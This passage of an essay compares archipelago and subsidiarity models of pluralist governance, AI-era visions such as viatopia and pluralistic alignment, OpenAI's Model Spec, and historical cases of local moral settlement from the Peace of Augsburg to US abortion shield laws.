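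The contrast is less sharp in states that adopted a federal system to avoid breaking up, which Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli call "holding together" federations. These states often let groups that disagree on matters such as language and religious holidays set their own policies. Subsidiarity then works partly like an archipelago, though it still depends on everyone wanting, or at least accepting, the state's survival.

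### Follesdal's versions of the principle

How closely subsidiarity resembles an archipelago depends on the version of subsidiarity. Follesdal (2013), in *The principle of subsidiarity as a constitutional principle in international law*, argues that versions differ over the aims of the political order, the role of its subunits and who has the authority to apply the principle. Follesdal's later article with Muñiz Fraticelli describes five versions, roughly in order of how much authority they leave to the smaller units. The first four are in the table, and the fifth is based on liberal contract theory.

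| Version | Common aim | Can a local unit block central action? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althusius | Whatever every unit thinks leaves it better off than now | Yes | It sets no clear standard for how units treat their members |
| American confederalists | Mutual advantage and protection from tyranny | Yes, by veto, or with others where large majorities are necessary | Small groups can be tyrannical too |
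| Economic federalism | Efficient supply of public goods | No, and the others may overrule a free rider | It ignores unfair starting points and how people come to want what they want |
| Catholic personalism | Human flourishing, as God intends it | No, and the centre may interpret the principle | People who reject this view of flourishing have no reason to accept the results |

Althusius's version of subsidiarity comes closest to an archipelago, and it most resembles Kukathas's Federation. It does not require communities to agree on ends, and it protects them strongly from interference. It also has the Federation's main fault of offering little to a person whose own community treats her badly.

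Apartheid's defenders in South Africa appealed to a Dutch doctrine related to subsidiarity, "sovereignty in one's social circle", which is associated with Abraham Kuyper. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli regard this as a perversion of the idea, because the state created the so-called homelands and forced black South Africans into separation. Kuyper had wanted such groupings to be voluntary. The case is also a warning for archipelagos, since a principle that protects existing communities does not determine who may draw their boundaries.

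James Madison argued against the confederalists that a small society has fewer parties and interests, so a majority forms more easily and can more easily oppress the rest. An archipelago deliberately sorts people into like-minded communities, which by Madison's reasoning would make life more dangerous for anyone who changes her mind after joining.

In the 2025 book, Follesdal arranges theories of subsidiarity between two poles. Immunity-protecting theories shield local units from outsiders, while person-promoting theories value local units for what they do for individuals. Follesdal finds person-promoting theories easier to justify, because immunity-protecting theories have no "quality control" over how local authorities treat people. But person-promoting theories also give weaker support to local power, since a community that fails its members loses its claim to be left alone. The choice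 between the two kinds of theory resembles the choice between Kukathas's Federation and his Union, although a person-promoting theory still favors local decisions by default and requires anyone who wants to intervene to justify it.

None of this gives an individual a right of exit. A few of Follesdal's historical examples include a way out, but only for groups. In early Ganda society, in what is now Uganda, a tribal head dissatisfied with the chief could withdraw from the chief's jurisdiction. This gave the tribes some power over the chief, who had to keep serving their interests. But it was a form of secession, and it didn't help a member of the tribe who disliked its head.

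### Applying the principle to AI

The Catholic Church recently applied its social teaching to AI in the *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli find a clear early expression of Catholic subsidiarity. By choosing that date, Leo XIV placed AI among the subjects, such as wages and property, to which popes have applied that tradition.

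*Quadragesimo Anno* contains an argument that bears on AI companies. Pius objected to the concentration of economic power in a few hands, often managers of other people's money, and he wanted public authority to keep competition within limits. He also condemned the transfer of work to a "greater and higher association" when smaller ones could do it, and such an association need not be the state. If one company's AI companion is bringing up children in ten thousand towns, then by this reasoning the company may have taken over work that belongs to families and schools, even if no government has interfered. Archipelago theorists worry mainly about the authority above the communities, and they can overlook a supplier on which every community depends.

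The European test gives different answers to different questions about AI. Suppose a global layer has adopted the test and a school wants to decide when pupils may use an AI tutor for their essays. The aim is for them to learn to write. Their teachers can see whether they are learning, a bad rule mostly affects the school's own pupils, and the school can change it next term. The school can achieve the aim sufficiently, so the decision stays with the school.

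The higher level may still have a duty to help. Few schools could check whether a commercial AI tutor leaks pupils' data or slips advertising into its lessons. A central laboratory could run these checks once for thousands of schools and publish the results, leaving each school to decide how to respond.

Suppose a company in one community wants to train a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Almost all communities, including those that agree on little else, want to prevent a man-made epidemic, but they cannot do it separately. If ninety-nine communities ban such training and one permits it, people in all hundred are at risk, because infections and copied models cross borders. A common authority could hold every developer to the same standard, so both the scale and the effects of the problem justify acting at the higher level. Proportionality would then limit the authority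 to addressing that danger. It could require tests for biological capabilities and protection against theft, but it could not use the same power to decide what the model tells children about God.

Even in this case, the outcome depends on which version of subsidiarity applies. Under Althusius's version, the community that permits the training could block the rule by refusing its consent, whereas economic federalism would let the others overrule it as a free rider. The community might also argue that it is able to prevent the danger but has chosen not to, which is the Canadian puzzle again. The European wording is better suited to this problem if "the Member States" means all of them together, since together they cannot achieve the aim while one of them refuses.

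The test works well on the pathogen because nearly everyone shares the aim. It would not work on the online network's belief that companions are moral patients. The town does not share that belief, so it would reject the network's charge that it is failing to protect them. The two would have to agree on whether a companion's interests count before anyone could ask which level should act.

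## What do the AI-era versions propose?

Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander put no time limit on experiments in living. Writers who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) often think time is limited, because a few decisions made as superintelligence arrives could fix the course of history. Some of them have adapted the archipelago as a political order for the world after that. Others work on the AI itself, and want systems whose behaviour varies between communities within limits that apply everywhere.

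### A stage on the way

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks it is too early to choose a final form of society. He proposes aiming instead for a "viatopia", an intermediate society on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be (MacAskill 2026, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, also published by Forethought as *Viatopia*). He compares us to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

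MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopians aim for a particular ideal society, and he thinks their record is bad because later generations have found almost every proposed utopia appalling. Protopians, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill doubts that this would work when many huge problems arrive at once, because it gives no way to decide, for instance, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wisdom and security.

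The formal definition uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If that outcome is worth 100, a society with an even chance of reaching 100 or 0 would qualify. A society certain to reach exactly 50 would also qualify, even though it has no chance of a near-best future. The formula therefore includes societies that the description would exclude.

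MacAskill starts from John Rawls's "primary goods", the things that rational people want whatever else they want, and looks for the equivalent for whole societies. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that help a society direct its own future, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging debate so that better arguments win, but he does not design the institutions.

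MacAskill remarks in a footnote that Nozick's meta-utopia can be read as a proposal for viatopia. He considers Alexander's Archipelago similar, along with the "morally exploratory world" of his own book *What We Owe the Future*, in which people's free choices would lead to the best societies winning out over time. Nozick wanted many communities mainly because different communities suit different people. In a morally exploratory world, the variety is instead a way of searching for the best societies, and the search could succeed even if nearly everyone ended up in the same kind of society. But it works only if whatever attracts people to a society is also what makes it good. It could fail if, for example, many people were drawn to a community that lived in luxury off the labour of suffering digital minds.

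In the replies to MacAskill, Wei Dai objects that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and he expects AI to worsen this disagreement or not reduce it enough. David Mathers asks why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. The image of higher ground is a fairly good reply to Mathers for peace and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. It doesn't help with Dai's objection, because people who disagree about values will also disagree about whether a debate is going well.

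### Permanent frameworks

Liberal pluralists would accept many of the same institutions but have less reason to regard them as temporary. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that supporters of viatopia keep options open because nobody yet knows what is best, whereas liberal pluralists protect exit because they think domination is wrong. Their objection to domination would still hold if somebody discovered the best society, so they would continue to protect the right to leave.

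The survey lists the conditions for this to work. Leaving must remain possible when some agents are vastly more capable than others, and there must be somewhere to go. Communities must agree on the rules of the framework while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Somebody must be able to contain agents with unlimited appetites, and competition must not make all communities alike.

Digital minds complicate the right of exit because someone could design them never to want to leave, however badly their lives go. Nozick excluded such cases from his model by stipulation. A real global layer would have to regulate which minds people may create, a much larger role than keeping the peace.

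*Mapping Positive Visions* favours liberal pluralism even though a permanent framework is also a kind of lock-in. It argues that if people must lock something in, it should be the arrangement that leaves the most options open within it. It suggests treating the framework like a constitution, which people can amend, but only with difficulty.

Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, also want a lasting framework, but they rely on markets and democracy more than on exit. They ask which institutions are most likely to produce good outcomes, rather than what the best future would contain. As an illustration, they describe a civilisation of humans and AIs spread over many planets, some of them fairly isolated and self-governing. Many federated levels sit above the planets, and the wider levels have weaker requirements. The broadest agreements cover only the basic rules needed for peaceful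 relations. This looks more like a federation than like Alexander's UniGov, though the illustration gives no test, such as subsidiarity, for deciding which level should have which power.

Goldstein and Salib respond to fears of lock-in by arguing that it would require a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to prevent one from emerging. The argument assumes that advanced AI emerges in liberal democracies and that these checks still work when it does.

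Their account of moral progress is harder to combine with an archipelago. They argue that liberal institutions force people to meet rival values if they want to get anything done. A moral visionary can protect his beliefs by retreating to the desert, but he may die there and his ideas may be lost. Their account therefore requires isolation to put people at a disadvantage. UniGov would reduce that disadvantage by defending secluded communities at everyone's expense and keeping out broadcasts they did not want.

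Goldstein and Salib also see a danger in giving votes to AIs, which are cheap to copy and easy to shape. Whoever bought the most computing power could end up with the most votes. They suggest denying votes to AIs that merely carry out particular people's wishes, capping the AIs' total share of the vote, or requiring random variation in AIs' political views when they reproduce. A federation could hardly leave such rules to each community, because if higher levels counted votes by population, a community could outvote all the others by creating more AI voters.

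Goldstein and Salib call viatopia "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but might not be in practice. Suppose a small group with good morals could try to seize power and end democracy. The coup has a 20% chance of producing a society worth 50% of the possible maximum, so its expected value is 10%. A liberal strategy is certain to produce a society worth 45%. The liberal strategy is far better on average, yet only the coup offers any chance of a formal viatopia.

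Goldstein and Salib say they are not sure which strategy a viatopian should prefer. MacAskill's definition sets a threshold but doesn't require maximising the chance of crossing it. He also allows for the view that a future cannot be near-best if a dictator, however benevolent, seized power to bring it about. The example is a good warning against treating the threshold as a target, but it doesn't show that viatopia favours coups.

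Their criticism of the long reflection is more damaging. An economy growing at 3% a year would be more than 360 times as large after 200 years, so a society that wanted to think for two centuries before changing much would have to prevent even modest growth. MacAskill answers that superintelligence might make the reflection short. Goldstein and Salib then ask what happens if an AI does the reflecting and reaches conclusions people reject. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, and trying to persuade them may fail.

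### Dividing space between kinds of values

The essay *Stratified Utopia* proposes dividing the universe between two kinds of values, which often coexist in the same person. "Mundane" values concern things like family, parties and holy places. They are satisfied by a human-scale amount of resources, preferably near Earth. "Exotic" values, such as maximising total wellbeing, always benefit from more resources, wherever those resources are. Earth and its surroundings could therefore be devoted to mundane values and the distant galaxies to exotic ones.

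Suppose 1% of the universe is enough to leave the mundane values 99% satisfied, while the exotic values' satisfaction is proportional to their share. An equal split would leave the exotic values only half satisfied and add almost nothing for the mundane ones. Giving the exotic values 99% of the universe would leave both sides 99% satisfied. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule, is the division with the highest product of the two sides' gains. That product is about 0.98 for the lopsided split and at most 0.5 for the equal one.

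*Stratified Utopia* imagines ten levels spreading outward from Earth. The innermost is today's world without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out come very long lives, then redesigned bodies, then simulated worlds, and at the edge perhaps matter arranged to satisfy some ideal with nobody there to enjoy it. The essay puts the likelihood of something like this at about 5%. Supporters of the nearer and farther levels would need comparable influence when the universe is divided, they would have to go on wanting different things, and the division would have to last. People who care about status might break it by claiming distant galaxies to outrank their neighbours. A reader of the essay adds that many people would object to giving most of the universe to projects with no happy beings in them, so rival long-term ideals would have to share the outer region.

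According to the essay, markets, war or an autocrat with mixed preferences could produce the same division as a bargain, so it need not rest on anyone's consent. The division also requires "firewalls" that stop information from flowing inward. Someone living near Earth might then be free to move outward but unable to find out what was there, which is the problem that UniGov's compulsory class was meant to solve.

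| Proposal | What it asks of communities | What it asks of the global layer | What it asks of AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viatopia, with the archipelago as one form | Keep reflecting on their values | Keep catastrophic risk very low and the arrangement stable | No particular design |
| Liberal pluralism | Let members go and leave other communities alone | Protect exit even against much stronger agents | Never impose values, however sure they are of them |
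| Long-term liberalism | Trade and govern themselves democratically | Set only basic rules at the widest level | Accept legal duties, with rights if they have goals of their own |
| Stratified utopia | Keep to their own region | Uphold the division and the firewalls | Possibly, make the agreement binding |

### AI that varies by community

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI for people with conflicting values. A developer might train a model to describe the range of opinion on a disputed question, or let each community instruct the model to answer by its own standards. If the girl in the congregation asks her companion whether the faith is true, a model built to describe opinion would tell her what believers and sceptics think, while one instructed by the congregation would answer as the elders wished.

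Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue for the second approach in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own name. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition depends on something close to this axiom, because it treats much present disagreement as error that better thinking would remove.

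One proposal borrows the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of society as a quilt of communities with different values. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise stitch them together. People may obey a rule they disagree with because they respect the procedure, benefit from the system or fear the police. AI developers would then ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

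Leibo and colleagues set out four principles for AI systems:

- **Contextual grounding.** The system needs to know where it is and whom it is dealing with. A model that cannot tell a quiet library from a casino has to behave as if it were always in the library.
- **Community customization.** Communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within broader social limits. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be unacceptable from technical support.
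- **Continual adaptation.** The system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its initial training.
- **Polycentric governance.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators each decide some matters, so authority has many overlapping centres.

Leibo and colleagues argue that a single system for everybody becomes bland because it must suit the strictest setting, and that a more capable model would have the same problem. This is persuasive about tone and manners, but less so about AI companions, because adults and children in one community may need different things from the same system. Continual adaptation has a similar weakness. Leibo and colleagues want feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but a child's approval is poor evidence about a companion that taught her what to approve of.

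The quilt also needs limits that apply everywhere. Leibo and colleagues accept that preventing human extinction requires collective action, and that a community may benefit from the safety others provide without contributing to it. But they argue that supposedly neutral principles always carry assumptions from a particular moral tradition. If they are right, no list of fixed limits can be neutral, so it matters a great deal who writes it.

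### Companies as authors of the common rules

AI companies now write such lists for their own products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires models to follow instructions from users and developers (the businesses that build products on a model), except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* lists the order of authority in a later version of the spec as root, system, developer and user. When instructions conflict, those from the higher level prevail.

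OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that nobody outside the company can change the top-level rules, while most other rules are defaults that can be changed.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule, at root or system level | No help with making a bomb | OpenAI only |
| User-level default | Truthfulness and objectivity | A developer or user, by explicit instruction |
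| Guideline-level default | Tone and style | A developer or user, even by implication |

The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, covering catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the chain of command. OpenAI expects AI to become a basic technology like the internet, and claims to limit intellectual freedom only where this is necessary for the whole range of people who will use it. It does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative, because training them to accept or refuse instructions based on OpenAI's idea of the social good would make the company a judge of morality in general. OpenAI also has its own reason to set limits, since one of the document's three stated goals is to maintain the company's licence to operate.

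These are close to an archipelago theorist's reasons for a thin global layer. The rules prevent serious harm and leave most questions of value to the people using the system. Suppose the congregation built its companion on an OpenAI model. The elders would be the developer, and the families would be the users. The elders could explicitly ask for a religious point of view, but OpenAI has extra safeguards for users under eighteen and decides how far they extend. OpenAI would therefore help decide when those children's education becomes capture. Families who gave no instructions would get the company's defaults.

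OpenAI's rules differ from the global layer in how people can change or escape them. OpenAI invites public comment and says it has made many changes in response, but its own staff approve the final text. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the rules, points out that whoever controls the top level can change all the rules below it. A community that dislikes the rules can switch to another supplier, whose model will also have rules, or try to run its own model. OpenAI's rules govern only what its models do, so they don't help a member whose community won't let her leave.

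### Getting there

*Mapping Positive Visions* finds that most visions of a good future lack a theory of transition. They describe a stable world but skip the dangerous period in which AI is improving fast, the institutions for cooperation are unfinished and it is unsettled who will hold power. Liberal pluralism has this gap. Its supporters hope for technology that gives defence the advantage over attack, so that no community can conquer the rest, but nobody knows whether such technology will exist in time. *Stratified Utopia* estimates how likely its final order is and describes ways it might come about, but does not recommend steps towards it.

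MacAskill's viatopia essay also postpones the question of how to reach viatopia, but his Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* suggests first steps. It recommends preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives and delaying other events that could force civilisation onto a single path. Goldstein and Salib approve of several of its proposals, including giving citizens superintelligent advisers and extending the rule of law to space. Their own proposal is to reform the institutions that liberal countries already have.

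Goldstein and Salib disagree with MacAskill about who should own space. MacAskill fears that whoever takes its resources first will keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib would accept even first-come ownership in medium-sized holdings, because trade would later move resources to those who value them most, much as Rockefeller's early hold on oil did not last. In an archipelago, ownership affects more than efficiency, because people who leave a community need somewhere to start another one. Under first-come ownership, they would have to buy or rent it from whoever arrived first.

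*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes the best available plan as basically "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". OpenAI's rules are already in use, so they need no transition, though the company usually writes them no more than three months ahead of what its models can do.

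## What happened when communities settled moral questions locally in the past?

The proposals for life after superintelligence are untested, but rulers and legislatures have often tried to keep the peace by leaving a moral question to smaller units. Five such attempts suggest, as a rough rule, that local settlement lasted where dissenters could live with it and outsiders did not consider the local practice an intolerable wrong. The attempts differ in who made the local decision and what happened to dissenters, and some fit the rule better than others.

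### One faith per ruler in the Holy Roman Empire

The Holy Roman Empire consisted of hundreds of principalities, cities and other territories under an elected emperor. By 1555 its Catholics and Lutherans had been quarrelling for more than thirty years. The University of Oregon's *Resolution of the Imperial Diet of Augsburg, 1555* translates the agreement the imperial assembly, or Diet, reached that year. The delegates thought the religious dispute too large to resolve in the time they had, so they postponed it and made peace first.

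Under the Peace of Augsburg, Catholic and Lutheran rulers promised not to attack each other over religion, and each ruler could choose either of the two faiths for his own lands. The peace excluded all other faiths. Bishops who governed territories did not have this choice, because a bishop who left the Catholic Church lost his office. The emperor's brother Ferdinand decreed that rule when the two sides could not agree on one. In free cities where both faiths already had followers, each had to leave the other alone.

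Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, a subject who disagreed with his ruler could sell his property and emigrate with his wife and children. The clause granting this early exit right also set part of the cost of leaving. He had to make the customary payment for release from serfdom and, in the translation in German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)*, pay any taxes he owed. A neighbouring prince could take him in, but could not protect dissenters who stayed behind against their own ruler. Kukathas's Federation likewise lets outsiders take in people who leave, but not protect dissenters who stay.

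Rulers could also use the arrangement against their subjects. *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, from German History in Documents and Images, points out that a prince could require people to accept his religion or emigrate. In practice, some people were forced to leave under a provision that gave them the right to.

The terms largely held for 63 years, according to Christian History Institute's *Reasons of state*. Meanwhile, Calvinism, which the peace did not recognise, was spreading, and the two recognised sides were fighting over church property. Duhamelle (2010), in a review of Ralf-Peter Fuchs's *Ein „Medium zum Frieden“*, explains that they interpreted the agreement's 1552 date differently. Catholics thought Protestant rulers could keep the church lands they had taken by then but take no more, while Protestants thought the date justified later seizures too. Protestant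 princes formed an armed alliance in 1608 and Catholics formed theirs in 1609. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618. In 1629 the emperor ordered Protestants to return the disputed lands, which helped to bring Sweden into the war.

### The reference year 1624

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, limited rulers' power to choose their territory's religion. In principle, religious property and worship had to return to what they had been on 1 January 1624. A Lutheran congregation that had worshipped publicly under a Catholic prince in 1624 could continue to do so, even if the prince objected.

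Nobody knows exactly why the negotiators settled on 1624. Duhamelle suggests it may have appealed to them because neither side had proposed it at first and neither knew in detail what it would gain. The negotiators also gave the rule no expiry date, to avoid repeating the trouble over 1552.

The treaty, as reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, also made life easier for dissenters. People whose faith had no place in their territory in 1624 could now worship at home, attend services nearby, and send their children to schools of their own faith abroad. They could not be excluded from guilds, hospitals or churchyards because of their religion. Emigrants no longer had to sell their property and could leave it with relatives and return to manage it. The editors write that the treaty ended rulers' power to make subjects conform or leave, but a later clause still covers subjects whose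 lord orders them to emigrate.

Calvinists gained the same standing as Catholics and Lutherans, though the Empire still tolerated no one else. In the Diet, the two religious parties had to settle religious disputes by agreement, so neither could outvote the other and take control of the central authority.

The 1624 rule often worked badly in individual cases. By 1651 the two sides had listed 119 disputed cases and considered only 31 of them resolved, and Protestants were still asking for a commission on the remaining disputes in 1709. Local officials applied the rule to the letter in only a minority of places. Duhamelle still credits it with building trust, because both sides could appeal to a limit that did not depend on whose theology was true. The arrangement remained the Empire's basic law on religion until 1803.

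### Religious courts in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman Empire let religious communities, called *millets*, keep their own family law without giving them territory. Greek Orthodox, Armenian and Jewish couples in Istanbul normally married and divorced before their own clergy. The historian Benjamin Braude has argued that arrangements varied a good deal before the nineteenth century, and that the account in older histories, in which Sultan Mehmed II created a single system after he took Constantinople in 1453, is largely a myth.

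The sultan granted the communities autonomy, which clergy and leading laymen exercised. The communities were not equal. Non-Muslims paid a special tax, and Islamic courts generally did not accept their testimony against Muslims. Muslim men could marry Christian or Jewish women, but Muslim women could not marry Christian or Jewish men.

A Christian or Jew in the Ottoman Empire who disliked the rules of her own community could take a dispute to the Islamic court, which was open to everyone, or convert to Islam. Some women used the court because it offered them a larger share of an inheritance or an easier divorce. But Islamic law as the Ottomans applied it punished leaving Islam with death. In 1843 the authorities executed an Armenian who had become a Muslim and then returned to Christianity. In 1844, under pressure from Britain and France, the Ottoman government promised to prevent such executions.

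Setting up a new community was also difficult. When the Armenian patriarch excommunicated Protestant converts in 1846, they lost the body that registered their marriages and represented them to the government. They regained legal standing only when the government recognised the Protestants as a separate community, again with British support.

Arrangements of this kind lasted for centuries, but in the nineteenth century they came under attack from nationalist movements that wanted their own states, European powers that claimed a right to protect Ottoman Christians, and reformers who wanted a common citizenship. In 1856 the sultan promised his subjects equality regardless of religion. The communities kept their courts, but control over marriage and schools did not protect them from the state. During the First World War the Ottoman government deported and killed most of its Armenian subjects.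 Turkey replaced religious family law with a civil code in 1926, while Lebanon and Israel still leave marriage largely to religious authorities.

### Dutch pillars

In the Netherlands, too, groups with different beliefs ran their own institutions while sharing a territory. Catholics were concentrated in the south, but about half lived elsewhere among Protestants and liberals. *Pillarization as a Process of Modernization* (Ellemers, 1984) describes how parliament settled several quarrels almost unanimously in 1917. Religious schools received full public funding, all men received the vote, and elections became proportional. Women received the vote two years later.

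Each large group then built, or went on building, what the Dutch call a pillar. A Catholic could go to a Catholic school and university, join a Catholic union, read a Catholic newspaper and play for a Catholic sports club. Even cattle breeders had separate associations. The government divided subsidies and broadcasting time among the groups in proportion to their size. The groups' leaders bargained with one another, and Ellemers argues that this worked partly because ordinary members stayed isolated and passive.

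Anyone could leave a pillar without moving house, and by 1930 about 14% of the population belonged to no church. But Kennedy and Zwemer (2010), in *Religion in the Modern Netherlands and the Problems of Pluralism*, show that leaving was harder for Catholics than for orthodox Protestants, who could switch to another denomination or party. Catholics had one church and one main party, and the church could threaten them with spiritual penalties. In 1954 the bishops forbade them to join a socialist union, read a socialist newspaper or listen to the socialist broadcaster. Historians disagree about how far Catholics obeyed, and Paul Luykx thinks many were indifferent to official teaching.

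The pillars began to lose their hold in the 1960s. The share of people without a church rose from 18% in 1960 to nearly 49% in 1985. As the welfare state grew, people no longer depended on religious bodies for support. Television brought other groups' ideas into their homes. Public money also let the pillars replace volunteers with professionals, who cared less about doctrine. Some historians add that Catholics and orthodox Protestants had by then won the equal standing they had organised for, so they needed the pillars less.

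That account may be too simple. Van Dam, in *Een wankel vertoog*, calls the usual story of the decline a caricature, and local studies have found that many places never divided neatly into pillars. The school settlement also survived the decline. Two-thirds of Dutch primary schools are privately run, most of them Catholic or Protestant, according to Meelissen.

The Dutch case is also less demanding than the others, because the pillars ran schools and newspapers but did not make their own criminal or family law. The Netherlands legalised abortion, euthanasia and same-sex marriage for the whole country.

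### Slavery and popular sovereignty

The United States Congress tried to settle the much graver question of slavery locally. Since 1820 federal law had banned slavery in most of the territory that became Kansas and Nebraska. The Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854 repealed the ban and left the settlers "perfectly free to form and regulate their domestic institutions in their own way". Senator Stephen Douglas, who wrote the bill, called this popular sovereignty. Enslaved people had the most at stake, but they could neither vote nor leave.

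The act also failed to settle who belonged to the community that was deciding. Supporters and opponents of slavery both sent settlers to Kansas. In March 1855 thousands of men from the neighbouring slave state of Missouri crossed over to vote in the election for the territorial legislature. More than 6,000 people voted, although a census had found fewer than 3,000 eligible voters. The new legislature protected slavery and made it a crime to deny that people had a right to hold slaves in Kansas. Opponents set up a rival government, and armed bands on both sides began to raid and kill. The historian Dale Watts counted 56 political killings in the territory between 1854 and 1861.

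In 1857 the Supreme Court undermined the scheme by ruling in the Dred Scott case that Congress could not ban slavery in a territory. This made it doubtful that a legislature created by Congress could ban it either. Kansas joined the Union as a free state in January 1861, after several Southern states had seceded.

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 had meanwhile made the federal government deny enslaved people the right of exit. An enslaved person who reached a free state had left the community that enslaved her, but federal officials could send her back. A commissioner heard the case without a jury, and she could not testify. He received ten dollars if he sent her back and five if he did not. Anyone who hid a fugitive risked prison. The commissioner could also require bystanders to help, whereas nobody in Kukathas's Federation has to return an escaped captive.

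The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it harder for Northerners to treat slavery as the South's own affair. In 1854 troops and marshals marched Anthony Burns, who had escaped from Virginia, through Boston to the ship that took him back. Some Northern states passed personal liberty laws, which kept their officials and jails from helping slave catchers or gave alleged fugitives legal protection. South Carolina listed these laws among its reasons for seceding in 1860. Slaveholders who wanted local control over slavery had relied on federal force outside their own states, and they treated Northern states' refusal to help as a breach of the constitutional bargain.

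### Abortion after 2022

Mother Jones' *Shield laws are working* (2026) describes the personal liberty laws as perhaps the closest precedent for the dispute over abortion shield laws now before the Supreme Court. In 2022 the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and left abortion law largely to the states. Thirteen states ban abortion at all stages of pregnancy, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama, other states, go to SCOTUS to fight abortion shield laws* (2026), while most Democratic-controlled states have adopted protections for it.

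A resident of a state that bans abortion can campaign against the ban, move away, or travel to another state for an abortion. The Guttmacher Institute, which supports abortion rights, estimated that about 170,000 people crossed state lines for one in 2023 and about 155,000 in 2024. But many people now avoid the expense of travel by ordering pills by post after an online consultation. *US states label abortion drugs a 'public nuisance'* (2026) gives Guttmacher's count of about 91,000 such abortions in states with total bans in 2025, up from 74,000 the year before.

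Shield laws in eight states protect providers who prescribe abortion pills to patients in states with bans. In most states with shield laws, police may not serve another state's arrest warrant on a provider, court clerks may not issue subpoenas, and the governor may not sign an extradition order. Louisiana has tried to prosecute doctors in New York and California, and both states' governors refused to hand them over, as WWNO's *Murrill asks SCOTUS to strike down ‘shield laws’* (2026) reports.

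On 30 September 2026 Louisiana, Alabama and Arkansas asked the Supreme Court to strike down the shield laws of New York, California and Massachusetts. They also sued about thirty providers in a lower federal court. According to National Law Review's *Attorneys General of Three States File Two Sweeping Lawsuits*, the plaintiffs in the Supreme Court case argue that the Constitution requires states to respect each other's laws and forbids a policy of hostility to them. They also argue that states have equal authority, and that the shield laws let three states make abortion policy for the whole country. The defendant states are likely to answer that they regulate only what doctors do within their own borders.

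Much depends on where an abortion by post takes place. Telehealth rules usually treat care as happening where the patient is, which favours Louisiana. But a patient may take the two drugs in different places, and the pregnancy may end in a third. Both states appeal to local choice. Louisiana wants to enforce its law within its own borders, and New York accuses it of trying to impose that law on New York's doctors.

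The Supreme Court can hear disputes between states directly but rarely does. In May 2026 it refused to block the mailing of one of the drugs, mifepristone, while a separate case continues. *Abortion Shield Laws Face GOP Push at the Supreme Court* (Henderson, 2026) reports that by early December, 18 Republican attorneys general and 52 Republican members of Congress had urged the Court to take the shield-law case.

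Alexander's UniGov would satisfy neither side. It would stop abortion pills at the border but pay for the patient to travel out, and a state that regards abortion as killing would be unlikely to accept that.

An AI service can cross a border more easily than a parcel can. If a mother in the town that bans AI companions secretly used one from elsewhere, the town could argue that the companion was raising a child within its borders, while the supplier could argue that it was only running a computer where it was based.

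### How well does the rule fit?

| Case | Could dissenters live with it? | Did outsiders find the practice intolerable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire after 1555 | Some could, by conforming or leaving, but Calvinists had no legal place | Many thought the other faith damnable, but they put up with it for a time | Largely held for 63 years, then war |
| Empire after 1648 | More easily, since most could worship at least at home | Less often | Lasted until 1803 |
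| Ottoman millets | Many did, at a lower rank, but people who left Islam risked death | European powers increasingly objected | Lasted for centuries, then broke up amid reform and violence |
| Dutch pillars | Yes, and they could leave without moving | Rarely | Faded peacefully after about half a century |
| American slavery | Enslaved people could not | Yes, for a growing number of Northerners | Violence in Kansas, then civil war |
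| American abortion law | Some can, by travelling or ordering pills | Yes, on both sides | Unresolved |

Slavery fits the rule best, since it failed both conditions and ended in war. The Dutch pillars met both and still ended, because their members lost interest. The rule is therefore better at predicting whether a settlement stays peaceful than how long it lasts.

The Peace of Augsburg is harder to explain. Many Catholics and Lutherans believed that the other side was leading souls to hell, about as serious a wrong as a believer can imagine, yet they tolerated it for decades because fighting had not settled the matter. What people will tolerate evidently depends on how hard it is to stop as well as on how wrong they think it is. This makes the rule easy to abuse, because it explains nothing if the only proof that outsiders found a practice intolerable is that they eventually fought over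 it. The evidence is better for slavery, because abolitionists had been denouncing it in print for decades before the violence in Kansas.

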